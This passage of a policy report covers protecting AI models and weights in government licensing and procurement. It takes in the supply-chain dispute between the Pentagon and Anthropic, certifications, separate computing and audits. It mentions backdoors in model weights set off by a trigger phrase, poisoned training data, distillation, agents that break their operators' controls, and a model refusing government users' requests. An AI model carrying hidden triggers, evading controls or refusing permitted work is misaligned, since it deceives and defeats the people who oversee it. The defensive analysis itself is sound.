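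| If a foreign company buys a licensee | The owner can object if the contract allows it | The owner can object, and the other licensees carry on | The sale makes no difference |
| Secrecy of the weights | Possible | Possible, but harder with each new holder | Lost |

An exclusive licence is the easiest to supervise because the laboratory has only one company to watch. It also does the most damage if a hostile owner acquires that company, since the new owner could shut American competitors out of the technology. The government itself could still use the invention, but an American competitor would have to wait for the laboratory to end the licence or for the government to use its limited power to require additional licences.

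Non-exclusive licences avoid that outcome but attract less scrutiny. Agencies need not announce them, and the Bayh-Dole manufacturing preference does not apply to them. UniEnergy's battery licence was non-exclusive, so the laboratory could have licensed American competitors, but a Chinese company was still able to use the technology. Each additional licensee of model weights also adds employees, investors and servers that the laboratory cannot control.

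With open release, the laboratory has no licence terms to enforce and no licensee to screen. It should assume that every foreign state has a copy from the first day. The published version is no longer secret, although the laboratory can withhold later versions and unpublished training data. Open release can still be the better choice, partly because outside researchers can examine the model for faults. For a green model of modest value, a licence with careful terms may also cost more to administer than the protection is worth.

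The laboratory can also keep the weights on its own servers and let companies send questions to the model. It can then cut off a company within minutes of learning that it has a new owner, which would not be possible if the licence included the weights. The company could still copy much of the model's behaviour through distillation, and the laboratory would have to pay to run the service.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a laboratory unsure of the model's sensitivity has reason to start with hosted access or a short non-exclusive licence. It can publish the weights later if the model proves less sensitive than feared.

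## Screening AI that an agency buys

When an agency buys AI, officials ask whether the supplier, or the maker of any part of its product, could give a foreign state access to government data or a way to alter the system. In a licence or joint project, they worry instead about what the other party will take away.

Suppose an agency wants an assistant that summarises its case files. The seller is American, and its owners pass the checks described earlier. But the seller built the assistant by further training a model that a Chinese company had published, paid a contractor in a third country to label examples, and runs the service on rented servers. A check of the seller's owners would miss all this. A full review has five steps: checking the supplier, tracing the parts, writing the contract, testing the system and, if the risk is still too high, excluding the product or the supplier.

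### The supplier and the parts of its product

The threat check covers the supplier's owners and anyone with access to the running system. Unlike a passive investor, who may never see the system, a support engineer with an administrator's password can copy files every day. Officials need to know where those engineers work, who employs them and whether a foreign government could pressure them.

The risk depends largely on where the system runs. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier receives every question that agency staff type. If the agency runs it on its own closed network, the supplier may receive no data after delivery, and the main risk is in what the supplier delivered.

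| Part | What officials ask | What a foreign state could do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Who trained the model, and did the supplier start from someone else's weights? | Train in a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase sets off |
| Training data | Who collected and labelled it? | Plant false or slanted examples |
| Code | Which outside software packages does it use, and who maintains them? | Add instructions that send data out |
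| Hosting and support | Where are the servers and the engineers? | Read questions and files, or cut off the service |
| Updates | Who can issue a new version? | Replace a tested version with an altered one |

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it was intended to behave, so a model's origin matters more than that of ordinary software, whose source code programmers can read line by line. The form in which an agency gets the model also matters. A Chinese company's phone app sends each question to the company's servers. If the agency instead runs the company's published weights on a machine with no outside connection, the model cannot send data out, but it could still have a hidden behaviour, such as writing faulty code when a particular name appears in a request.

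### Contract terms and DOE's counterintelligence clause

The contract can specify where the system runs, bar the supplier from training other models on the agency's data, require notice before a component changes, and let the agency refuse a new version. NSPM-11 already requires national security agencies to secure the right to refuse a new version.

DOE's counterintelligence clause, number 952.204-74, deals with the contractor's people instead. Under the text in the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence* (2024), a contractor must take "all reasonable precautions" to protect the department's programmes, technology, staff and information from foreign intelligence activity, whether it serves a government or an industry. The duty extends to sensitive information that is not classified. The contractor must follow the current version of DOE's counterintelligence order and appoint qualified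 employees as counterintelligence officers. Those officers:

- brief and debrief employees who travel abroad or deal with foreign nationals;
- write documented reports on suspicious activity and on attempts to target staff;
- report such concerns immediately to the counterintelligence division at DOE headquarters;
- assist other intelligence agencies where the rules require it.

If a stranger at a conference asked an engineer which DOE office used the company's model and for what, the officer would have to report the approach. These duties suit a company that runs a laboratory but would heavily burden a ten-person software firm. The clause also doesn't cover where a model came from, who may update it or where it runs, so an agency that buys AI has to write those terms separately.

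### Testing before use

The Pentagon's procedure for testing Anthropic's model Claude became public through a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. A delivered model does not change until Anthropic trains a complete replacement, so the Pentagon can test every change.

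Testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, however, and thousands of ordinary prompts could fail to reveal a behaviour that depends on a rare phrase. Justice Department lawyers argued in the same case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Because that difficulty applies to every supplier's model, it is a good reason to keep models on isolated networks and limit what they may do without a person's approval, but not to distrust one company more than another.

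### The fiscal 2026 defence and intelligence acts

Congress put several of these steps into Public Law 119-60, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The law contains both the defence and intelligence authorisation acts for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the defence sections in the table below. The intelligence sections come from the text of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

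| Section | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Pentagon | A security policy for all its AI systems, covering counterfeit parts, poisoned data, jailbreaks and unauthorised access |
| 1513 | Pentagon | Physical and cyber security requirements for buying AI |
| 1532 | Pentagon | A ban on buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
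| 1533 | Pentagon | A team to write one framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures and security requirements |
| 6601 | National Security Agency | Guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies | Policies on sharing AI systems, and model contract terms on rights |
| 6603 | Intelligence agencies | Standards for testing models in proportion to risk, and for secure places to test them before purchase |
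| 6604 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | Removal of the DeepSeek application from national security systems |

Two of the intelligence duties have deadlines. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write the first standards for removing DeepSeek. The intelligence agencies' chief information officer has a year, until 18 December 2026, to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse. Sections 6601 and 6603 set no deadline for the security guidance or the test standards, although agencies are already buying models.

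Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That plainly includes the phone app, but it may not include an American product built from DeepSeek's published weights. The Pentagon's ban also covers AI systems, so it is more likely to cover the assistant in the example. Both bans allow exceptions. The Defense Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation and some national security work, and the intelligence standards must provide exceptions for research and national security. Counterintelligence analysts, for instance, may need to run DeepSeek's models to learn what the models can do.

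### What section 612 would add

Section 612 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would extend the ban on one application to a class of suppliers. According to the Senate committee report on the bill, intelligence agencies would have to remove from national security systems any product or service of a Chinese entity on any of three lists: Commerce's Entity List, the Pentagon's section 1260H list, and a Treasury list of companies tied to China's military industry. This would include the AI services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Because the lists change, a product that an agency bought lawfully could be banned months later.

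The section would also require a security assessment before an intelligence agency bought some information and communication technology made in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or any product or service from an entity that the Chinese government wholly or partly owns, controls or is "otherwise connected to". If the state bank in the ownership example were Chinese, an intelligence agency could not buy the start-up's model without an assessment, even though the start-up would not be on any list.

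"Otherwise connected to" could cover a great many companies, including some that only sell to a Chinese ministry. A broad test does less harm here than it would in section 6604 because it leads to an assessment, not a ban, provided that the agencies have enough analysts to do the work. The requirement would still not cover civilian agencies.

Section 711 of the same bill would also bar intelligence agencies from using AI systems that had generated sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless the agency added safeguards or the provider fixed the fault.

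### Rights in data and models

An agency can share a purchased system, or license it to a company, only as the purchase contract allows. Agencies generally buy ordinary commercial software under the licence that the seller offers to everyone. The Pentagon's usual rules give it wider rights to a system when it pays a larger share of the development cost.

| What the agency bought | Sharing with another agency | Licensing to a company |
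|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's servers | No, each agency needs its own access | No |
| A copy of a commercial model | Only if the licence allows it | Very unlikely |
| A model developed partly with government money | Usually, for government purposes | Usually only for government work, at least for some years |
| A model developed wholly with government money | Usually yes | Usually yes, although the developer normally keeps ownership |

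Those rules cover software and technical data, and weights do not clearly count as either. A contract should therefore name the weights, the training data and any version that the supplier tunes on the agency's files. A tuned model can retain traces of those files, so the contract should also settle who keeps a copy. If the supplier keeps one and a foreign company later buys the supplier, that company gets a model tuned on government files.

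Ownership also matters when the government paid for all of the development. A developer that keeps ownership can sell the same model abroad, subject to export controls, without any of the reviews that a laboratory's own licence would go through.

Section 6602 encourages agencies to obtain broader rights in the AI they buy. It directs each intelligence agency to promote the sharing of custom code, models and weights, including those it bought, wherever agencies rely on common systems. The chief information officer must also supply model contract terms that address rights in data and reduce dependence on proprietary products. Sharing lets many users benefit from one careful screening, but it also spreads any hidden fault that the first agency misses. Broader rights also make it easier to exclude a supplier, because an agency that holds the weights and may move them to another host can keep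 using the system.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Exclusion is mainly meant for suppliers that a hostile state could use. In 2026 the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) used it against Anthropic, an American company it had awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had already put Anthropic through the ordinary supplier check, vetting it for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The dispute is separate from the Commerce Department's June export restriction on Anthropic's models.

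The dispute began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

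On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and two days later ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

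Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He described the two restrictions as an attempt to gain an "operational veto". He also objected that the company had sought a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

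Anthropic responded partly with technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts or reach, change or shut down a delivered model. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. On the operation, Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael based the "approval role" on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them for an exception to either restriction.

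### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but the differences between the definitions decided the cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
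| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the department free to end its contracts with the company in the ordinary way.

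The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, and that the law does not require a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, including one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic later resolved that incident.

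Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the section 4713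 order stands. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but that ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### A security power in a contract dispute

The Pentagon had a real operational concern, because a commander needs to know that a system will do what the contract allows, and a model that refuses at the wrong moment could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. But this is a reason to buy from another supplier, which both sides agreed the department could do. The designation mainly added a way to reach contractors who use Claude in the department's work. The government argued that its ordinary powers did not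 deal with the risk from such use. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this risk, and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to cover risky subcontractors.

The majority's reading could also make the label less informative. Nearly every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly every one could be a supply-chain risk under section 4713. An agency that sees a designation would then not know whether it signals foreign espionage or a failed negotiation. In Anthropic's case, the government's conduct suggested a failed negotiation. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

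Suppliers may also become less open. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Screening depends on suppliers disclosing what their products will not do. A company that fears designation might build the same limits into a model but say less about them, leaving the agency to discover them in use.

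The department's own regulation guards against mixing the two roles by requiring the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under section 3252. In this case the assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, who said that his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation. The government argued that the lapse was harmless, and Lin disagreed. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiation could have told the Secretary whether there was any evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

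## Certifications, conditions and follow-up

Before a transfer goes ahead, several people sign statements that the agency relies on. A party may certify facts about itself, such as a researcher's past jobs. An official, or a laboratory acting for one, may certify that a deal fits limits the agency approved earlier. The head of an agency may certify to Congress that an exception to a ban serves national security. The Department of Energy (DOE) uses all three kinds.

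| Certification | Who signs | What the signer attests | Evidence behind it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with a foreign researcher's CV | The researcher | The CV and immigration details are true and complete | The researcher's own knowledge, which officials can check against other records | The laboratory should not grant access |
| Disclosure of foreign ties in a funding application | The applicant and its main researchers | Their foreign jobs, funding and other connections | Their own records, which DOE compares with public and classified sources | DOE can refuse the award or remove the person |
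| Determination under a master scope of work | The contractor that runs the laboratory | The project is of a type that the contracting officer has approved | A comparison of the project with the approved description | The project needs individual approval |
| Waiver of the ban on entering weapons sites | The Energy Secretary, or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration for its sites | Admitting the person is in the national security interest | Whatever the agency has gathered on the person | The person cannot enter |

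### What each signature rests on

The Department of Energy requires foreign researchers who supply a CV "or equivalent document" to certify it to the best of their knowledge and belief. They also acknowledge that half-truths and omissions can bring penalties, that the information is material to DOE's decision on access, and that they must update it when circumstances change. People affiliated with countries of risk submit a questionnaire instead of a CV. The questionnaire presumably counts as an equivalent document, and a laboratory would be unwise to assume otherwise, because DOE worries most about these applicants. Researchers who already had access when DOE issued the order in March 2026 need not supply the newly required information until their next renewal.

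Organisations that apply for DOE grants must keep and enforce a written policy on conflicts of interest under a rule that took effect on 17 August 2026, according to CITI Program's *DOE Finalizes New Conflict of Interest and Commitment Policy Requirements*. Their researchers must disclose actual, potential and apparent conflicts, which can include foreign affiliations and outside appointments, and update the disclosure every year. The requirement may also apply to students, not only project leaders. Disclosures go first to the employer, which determines which ones it must report to DOE.

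If an old relationship looks risky, Turk's framework for grants and loans allows DOE to ask for confirmation that it has ended. Such a confirmation is hard to check. Reviewers can find a university web page that still lists a professor, but they are unlikely to find a private consulting payment.

Under the master scope determination in the U.S. Department of Energy's August 2026 order, the contractor applies the contracting officer's earlier written certification to each project it judges to fit. A wrong judgement is usually a mistake rather than a lie, and the contractor would probably lose its authority to approve projects.

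The waiver for weapons sites requires a certification from the Secretary, who must send it to the congressional defence committees before the visitor enters. The committees do not have to approve it, but the benefit is that one named official has to answer to Congress if the visitor turns out to be a spy. The order does not require the certification to be based on any particular intelligence report. Background checks, host duties and time limits still apply afterwards.

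### Penalties for false statements

The main criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement, or conceals a fact, in a matter before the federal government. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could have influenced an official decision. The usual maximum is five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person took anything or worked for a foreign state.

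Under the False Claims Act, a civil law, someone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal funds owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an institution that never checked its researchers' disclosures can be liable. Insiders can sue over a false claim on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The act works well for grant applications but poorly for visiting researchers, because a false CV that wins access to a laboratory is not normally a request for payment.

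The best known research case involved Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his ties to a Chinese talent programme and a university in Wuhan, but the government never charged him with spying. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

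Prosecutors accused Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, of hiding a position at a Chinese university while he worked on DOE and National Science Foundation grants. A jury convicted him in 2022 of wire fraud and making one false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions, and in July 2024 the federal appeals court in Denver threw out the last one, by two votes to one. The false statement was on a conflict-of-interest form that Tao had given to his university. The majority found too little evidence that the statement could have influenced any funding decision by either agency.

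DOE's statement for foreign researchers addresses that weakness by having the signer agree in advance that the information is material to the access decision. A court would still have to decide whether a particular omission could have mattered. The new conflict rule is more exposed to the problem because researchers again disclose to an employer. Prosecutors can now cite a DOE regulation that requires those disclosures, but they would still need to connect a false one to a decision DOE made.

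Institutions settle more often than they go to trial. In October 2023 Stanford University agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had left out foreign support for 12 of its academics in federal grant proposals. The settlement did not establish liability. The sum is small for a rich university, but the publicity and the cost of an investigation give research offices a reason to check what their staff declare.

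### Whether a certificate stops a spy

A person whom a foreign service has sent to a laboratory will sign any certification it requires. They already risk a much longer sentence for economic espionage than for a false certification, and may plan to be abroad before anyone finds the lie. Someone whom a service recruits two years into a project will have signed truthfully, so only the duty to update applies. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about his Chinese companies, which suggests that this duty does little to stop a determined insider. Direct evidence on deterrence is scarce, because people who decide not to apply rarely explain why.

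The certificate is more useful with people who would rather not lie. A researcher with an honorary post in Shenzhen may think it too trivial to mention until they read on the form that omissions count. Once the laboratory knows about the post, it can assess the risk and perhaps give the researcher different work.

The signed statement also helps after something has gone wrong. It makes it harder for the researcher to argue that nobody asked. Proving that a person served a foreign government is difficult, as the Ding case showed, but one employment record may be enough to prove that a CV left out a job. The laboratory can act without a conviction. Under DOE's access order, it may revoke access for a deliberate omission, and fraudulent documents must lead to suspension and removal from the site.

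A certification does harm if officials treat it as verification. A company's signature on a form about its owners does not prove that the information is true. Officials should record next to each certified fact whether anyone confirmed it and from what source, so that the next reviewer does not assume an unconfirmed claim was verified.

### Conditions on people and publications

Conditions limit what a party can do even if its statements are false. If DOE adds special terms to a grant to reduce a risk, it must include them in its plan for monitoring the project. A laboratory can write conditions into a licence or a CRADA.

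Suppose the Ohio battery company from the earlier example receives a copy of the model's weights. An access plan would list the machines that may hold the weights, the people who may open them and the person at the company who is responsible for both. The list of people should depend on who can copy the file. DOE's disclosure rules concentrate on those who contribute substantially to a project, such as lead researchers and managers, but a junior systems administrator may have wider access to the weights than any of them. The company should ask the laboratory before adding a name, and when someone leaves, it should close their account the same day.

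Publication review controls the slower loss of methods through papers and talks. For an AI project, a reviewer would look for the training recipe, the source and cleaning of the data, the results of failed experiments, and any plan to post the weights. The terms of the review can change the legal status of the research. Commerce's export rules generally allow a partner to check a draft for its own confidential information or patentable inventions without ending the fundamental research exclusion. If the partner or the agency may forbid publication altogether, the work normally loses the exclusion and needs a full export review. Most of this difficulty can be avoided by setting a short, fixed review period, after which the researchers may publish unless someone has identified a specific problem.

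### Separate computing and its limits

The strongest technical condition is to keep the weights on a separate system that staff can use but not copy from. The simplest version is a network with no internet connection and no working ports for removable drives. If the company needs some connection, it can cap how much data leaves.

The cap works well only for large models. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the network lets out one gigabyte a day, a thief needs 140 days to remove the model, which leaves many chances to catch the theft. The battery model might have only 100 million weights, which at four bytes each would take up 0.4 gigabytes and fit within one day's allowance. A laboratory that licenses small scientific models therefore needs to control individual files as well as total traffic.

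A closed network does not protect a model's weights from the network's own administrators, because a computer normally decrypts the weights into memory when it runs the model. In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The processor can decrypt the weights inside the enclave, where the machine's ordinary software cannot read them. Enclaves have had security flaws, and a large model may need specialised chips that support them.

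Neither measure protects conversations. In the OpenAI case described earlier, prosecutors allege that the engineer hid his recorder behind a television and that investigators found photographs of other areas of the building (Mint, *AI national security threat*, 2026).

### Security standards for model weights

Naming a security standard in a contract avoids arguments after a theft about what "reasonable security" means. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published by the policy research institute RAND in August 2026, proposes 262 controls adapted from the federal government's general catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation could put them in place within six to 12 months.

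Level 3 is meant to withstand organised criminals and insiders. RAND's scale has two higher levels for attacks by leading state hacking organisations, so a company that meets all 262 controls could still lose a model to a major intelligence service. Even Level 3 would be a heavy burden for a ten-person start-up. A laboratory could ask for it when the weights are valuable and unpublished, and offer hosted access to companies that cannot meet it.

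### The guidance Congress asked the NSA to write

In June 2025, four members of the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" with classified and public versions, according to MeriTalk. The playbook would have covered staff vetting, weaknesses in data centres and at AI developers, and a hypothetical plan for securing very advanced AI in a tightly controlled government setting.

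The version that became law in December 2025 is narrower. Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act, in the text from the U.S. Congress, directs the NSA to develop security guidance against the theft of AI technology by hostile states. The agency must identify:

- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage;
- the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them;
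- ways to detect and respond to attacks, and to recover from them.

The section does not mention staff vetting or a government-run facility. The NSA must publish the guidance, but may classify it and share it only with the organisations it chooses. The law sets no deadline.

As of early December 2026, the NSA did not appear to have published any document identified as the section 6601 guidance, though a classified version may exist. On its page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA's AI office, which now has that name, describes its role as developing and promoting good security practice and invites national laboratories to work with it. A laboratory could therefore ask the center for advice on a particular transfer without waiting for the guidance.

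Besides its May 2025 advice on data security, the agency has published guidance on related subjects. In March 2026 it covered risks in the AI supply chain, such as poisoned data and techniques that extract training data from a model, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that the agency issued with two others in October for AI agents that break their operators' controls. Those practices cover containing an AI system rather than preventing its theft.

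The September advisory on distillation comes closest to addressing theft. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised developers to look for unusual accounts, use too heavy for the subscription, and as many questions as a whole company would send, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. They also suggested slightly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. The advisory describes a grey market of resellers, or "transfer stations", that Chinese companies use to hide where their questions come from. Blocking Chinese addresses therefore gives a licensee little protection. Its contract should also require it to share warnings with its cloud provider.

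President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop guidance that sets baseline AI security practices for national security agencies. Four White House officials review the guidance before publication. The same deadline applied to partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint attack exercises and help securing data centres (White House). The baseline practices do not cover most civilian laboratories and their licensees, although they could adopt them voluntarily.

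Until the section 6601 guidance is public, a laboratory that wants a contract to include a standard for securing model weights has to choose one itself. Two laboratories may choose different standards, and a small licensee that works with both would have to meet both.

### Reporting changes after signing

Conditions and certificates go out of date, so the agreement has to make someone report changes. DOE's deadlines differ widely.

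| Change | Who reports it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign national with laboratory access changes jobs | The person, to the laboratory | 30 days |
| A researcher on a DOE award acquires a new conflict of interest | The researcher, to the employer | As soon as practicable, and within 15 days |
| A Genesis Mission participant's ownership changes in a way that involves a listed country | The awardee, to DOE | Immediately |
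| The owner of a DOE-funded invention comes under new control, under DOE's 2021 policy | The owner, to DOE | Six months |

DOE's access order also requires the laboratory to consider any relevant information it learns about a foreign national before approving access. If the laboratory learns the information after access has begun, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. After a suspension, it has 45 more days to reach a final decision. It must consult DOE's counterintelligence office before each of these decisions.

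Suppose a researcher takes a second job at a foreign military university on 30 January 2027 and reports it on the last permitted day, 1 March. The laboratory has until 31 March to make its first decision. If it suspends access that day, the final decision is due by 15 May. The researcher could have kept full access for 60 days after taking the job without either side missing a deadline.

The 30 days are a maximum, so under the order a laboratory can suspend access on the day it learns of the job. This is sensible when the person can open unpublished weights. An innocent researcher would lose some weeks of work, but a prompt review limits the harm. If the person works only on material that will be published, the laboratory can reasonably leave access in place while it investigates.

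### Audits

Self-reporting fails when people have a reason to hide what they should report, so DOE also does some checks itself. Background checks on foreign nationals automatically come up for renewal every two years if their access continues. Heads of field offices must also periodically appraise their laboratories' CRADAs, but these appraisals examine how the laboratory ran its programme. Any right to inspect the partner's servers has to come from the contract.

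Inspectors visiting a partner that holds weights could compare the access list with the current payroll, look for copies outside the approved machines, and check the logs for large transfers or work at odd hours. Logs are useful only if the partner's administrators cannot alter them, so the contract might require the partner to send the laboratory a copy of the logs as they are created. The laboratory can also give each licensee a slightly different version of the weights. If a copy turns up on the internet, the differences may show which licensee it came from, although further training can blur them.

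These measures cost money for as long as the deal lasts, which is partly why the Air Force prefers to refuse risky awards. A laboratory that cannot pay for inspections should count that against the deal before signing, because unchecked conditions give little more protection than a promise.

### Suspension and termination

A laboratory that suspects a leak should use any contractual right to suspend access, updates and support without waiting for the notice period to end. If it suspects theft, it should call the FBI before warning the partner, because a warning gives a thief time to destroy evidence.

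When the agreement ends, the partner normally returns or deletes the weights and signs a certificate that it has done so. The certificate is the partner's own statement, and it may be wrong even if made in good faith, for example because the partner forgot about its automatic backups. The certificate should therefore list each place where the partner kept the weights and cover any models the partner made by training them further. If the agreement did not mention those models, the partner may argue that it owns them.

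Agencies can also face pressure to keep a supplier rather than terminate its contract. For AI that national security agencies buy, NSPM-11 directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency may make exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. The agency's head must personally report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days of granting it. Unlike the certification for weapons sites, this report can arrive after the exception has taken effect, so it helps the White House notice a bad decision but not prevent it.

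### What nobody can get back

Once weights reach a country whose courts will not help the owner, the owner cannot delete them. It can win damages against a licensee within reach of American courts, withhold later versions and persuade American websites to remove a public copy. None of this stops a foreign laboratory from running the weights, training them further or using them to produce training data for other models. If the weights have become public, the owner may also lose trade secret protection for them.

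Know-how is even harder to contain than model weights. RAND observes in a report on protecting such knowledge that weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while knowledge of training methods is spread across code, messages and people's memories. Revoking engineers' access does not erase what they remember. A confidentiality agreement still legally binds them, but the laboratory will seldom learn that someone abroad has broken it.

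RAND estimates that better methods give AI developers the equivalent of about three times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a competitor that obtained a year's improvements could reach the same result with about a third of the computing power, or about a ninth with two years' improvements. In practice, a leak would reveal only some of the methods, and the competitor would need engineers able to use them.

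Rapid progress in AI makes old secrets less valuable. Other teams may discover a stolen training method independently within a year or two, and a better model will overtake the stolen one. A laboratory that learns of a leak early can release its next model sooner, change what it plans to share with other partners, and warn other laboratories that use the same method.

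## How well screening works and what it costs

Auditors can establish whether an agency carried out its checks, but it is much harder to find out whether those checks kept technology out of foreign hands. Nearly all the public evidence is about whether the checks were done, and most of it concerns research grants, which are far more numerous than laboratory licences. The evidence still matters for technology transfers because officials search the same government lists and rely on similar disclosures when they screen grants and licences.

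### Unread disclosures at the Pentagon

The Defense Department's inspector general issued *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* in May 2025. The report's official web entry lists it as classified, with no redacted version available. Reporters later obtained a declassified copy through an open records request, and Military Times published the main findings.

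The department had two people to oversee more than 27,000 research awards and had not asked for more staff. If each spent 1,800 hours a year on this alone, they would have eight minutes per award, barely enough to read a researcher's disclosures. The military services have their own research security staff, but about 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal foreign money or outside jobs. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also said they had not done a required annual check for researchers in banned talent programmes.

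The inspector general concluded only that the agencies "could be at an increased risk" of foreign influence, and none of this shows that a foreign state gained anything.

Under Secretary Emil Michael responded with a directive dated 7 January 2026. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the directive bars research grants to companies on the section 1260H list and sets up a shared repository of risk reviews. It also calls for more spot checks each year and for automated vetting "where practicable". The repository is needed because the Pentagon's research agencies had not been sharing their risk assessments, even when they were examining the same person. Automation addresses the staff shortage but not the missing documents, because a program cannot check a disclosure against government lists if nobody collected the disclosure.

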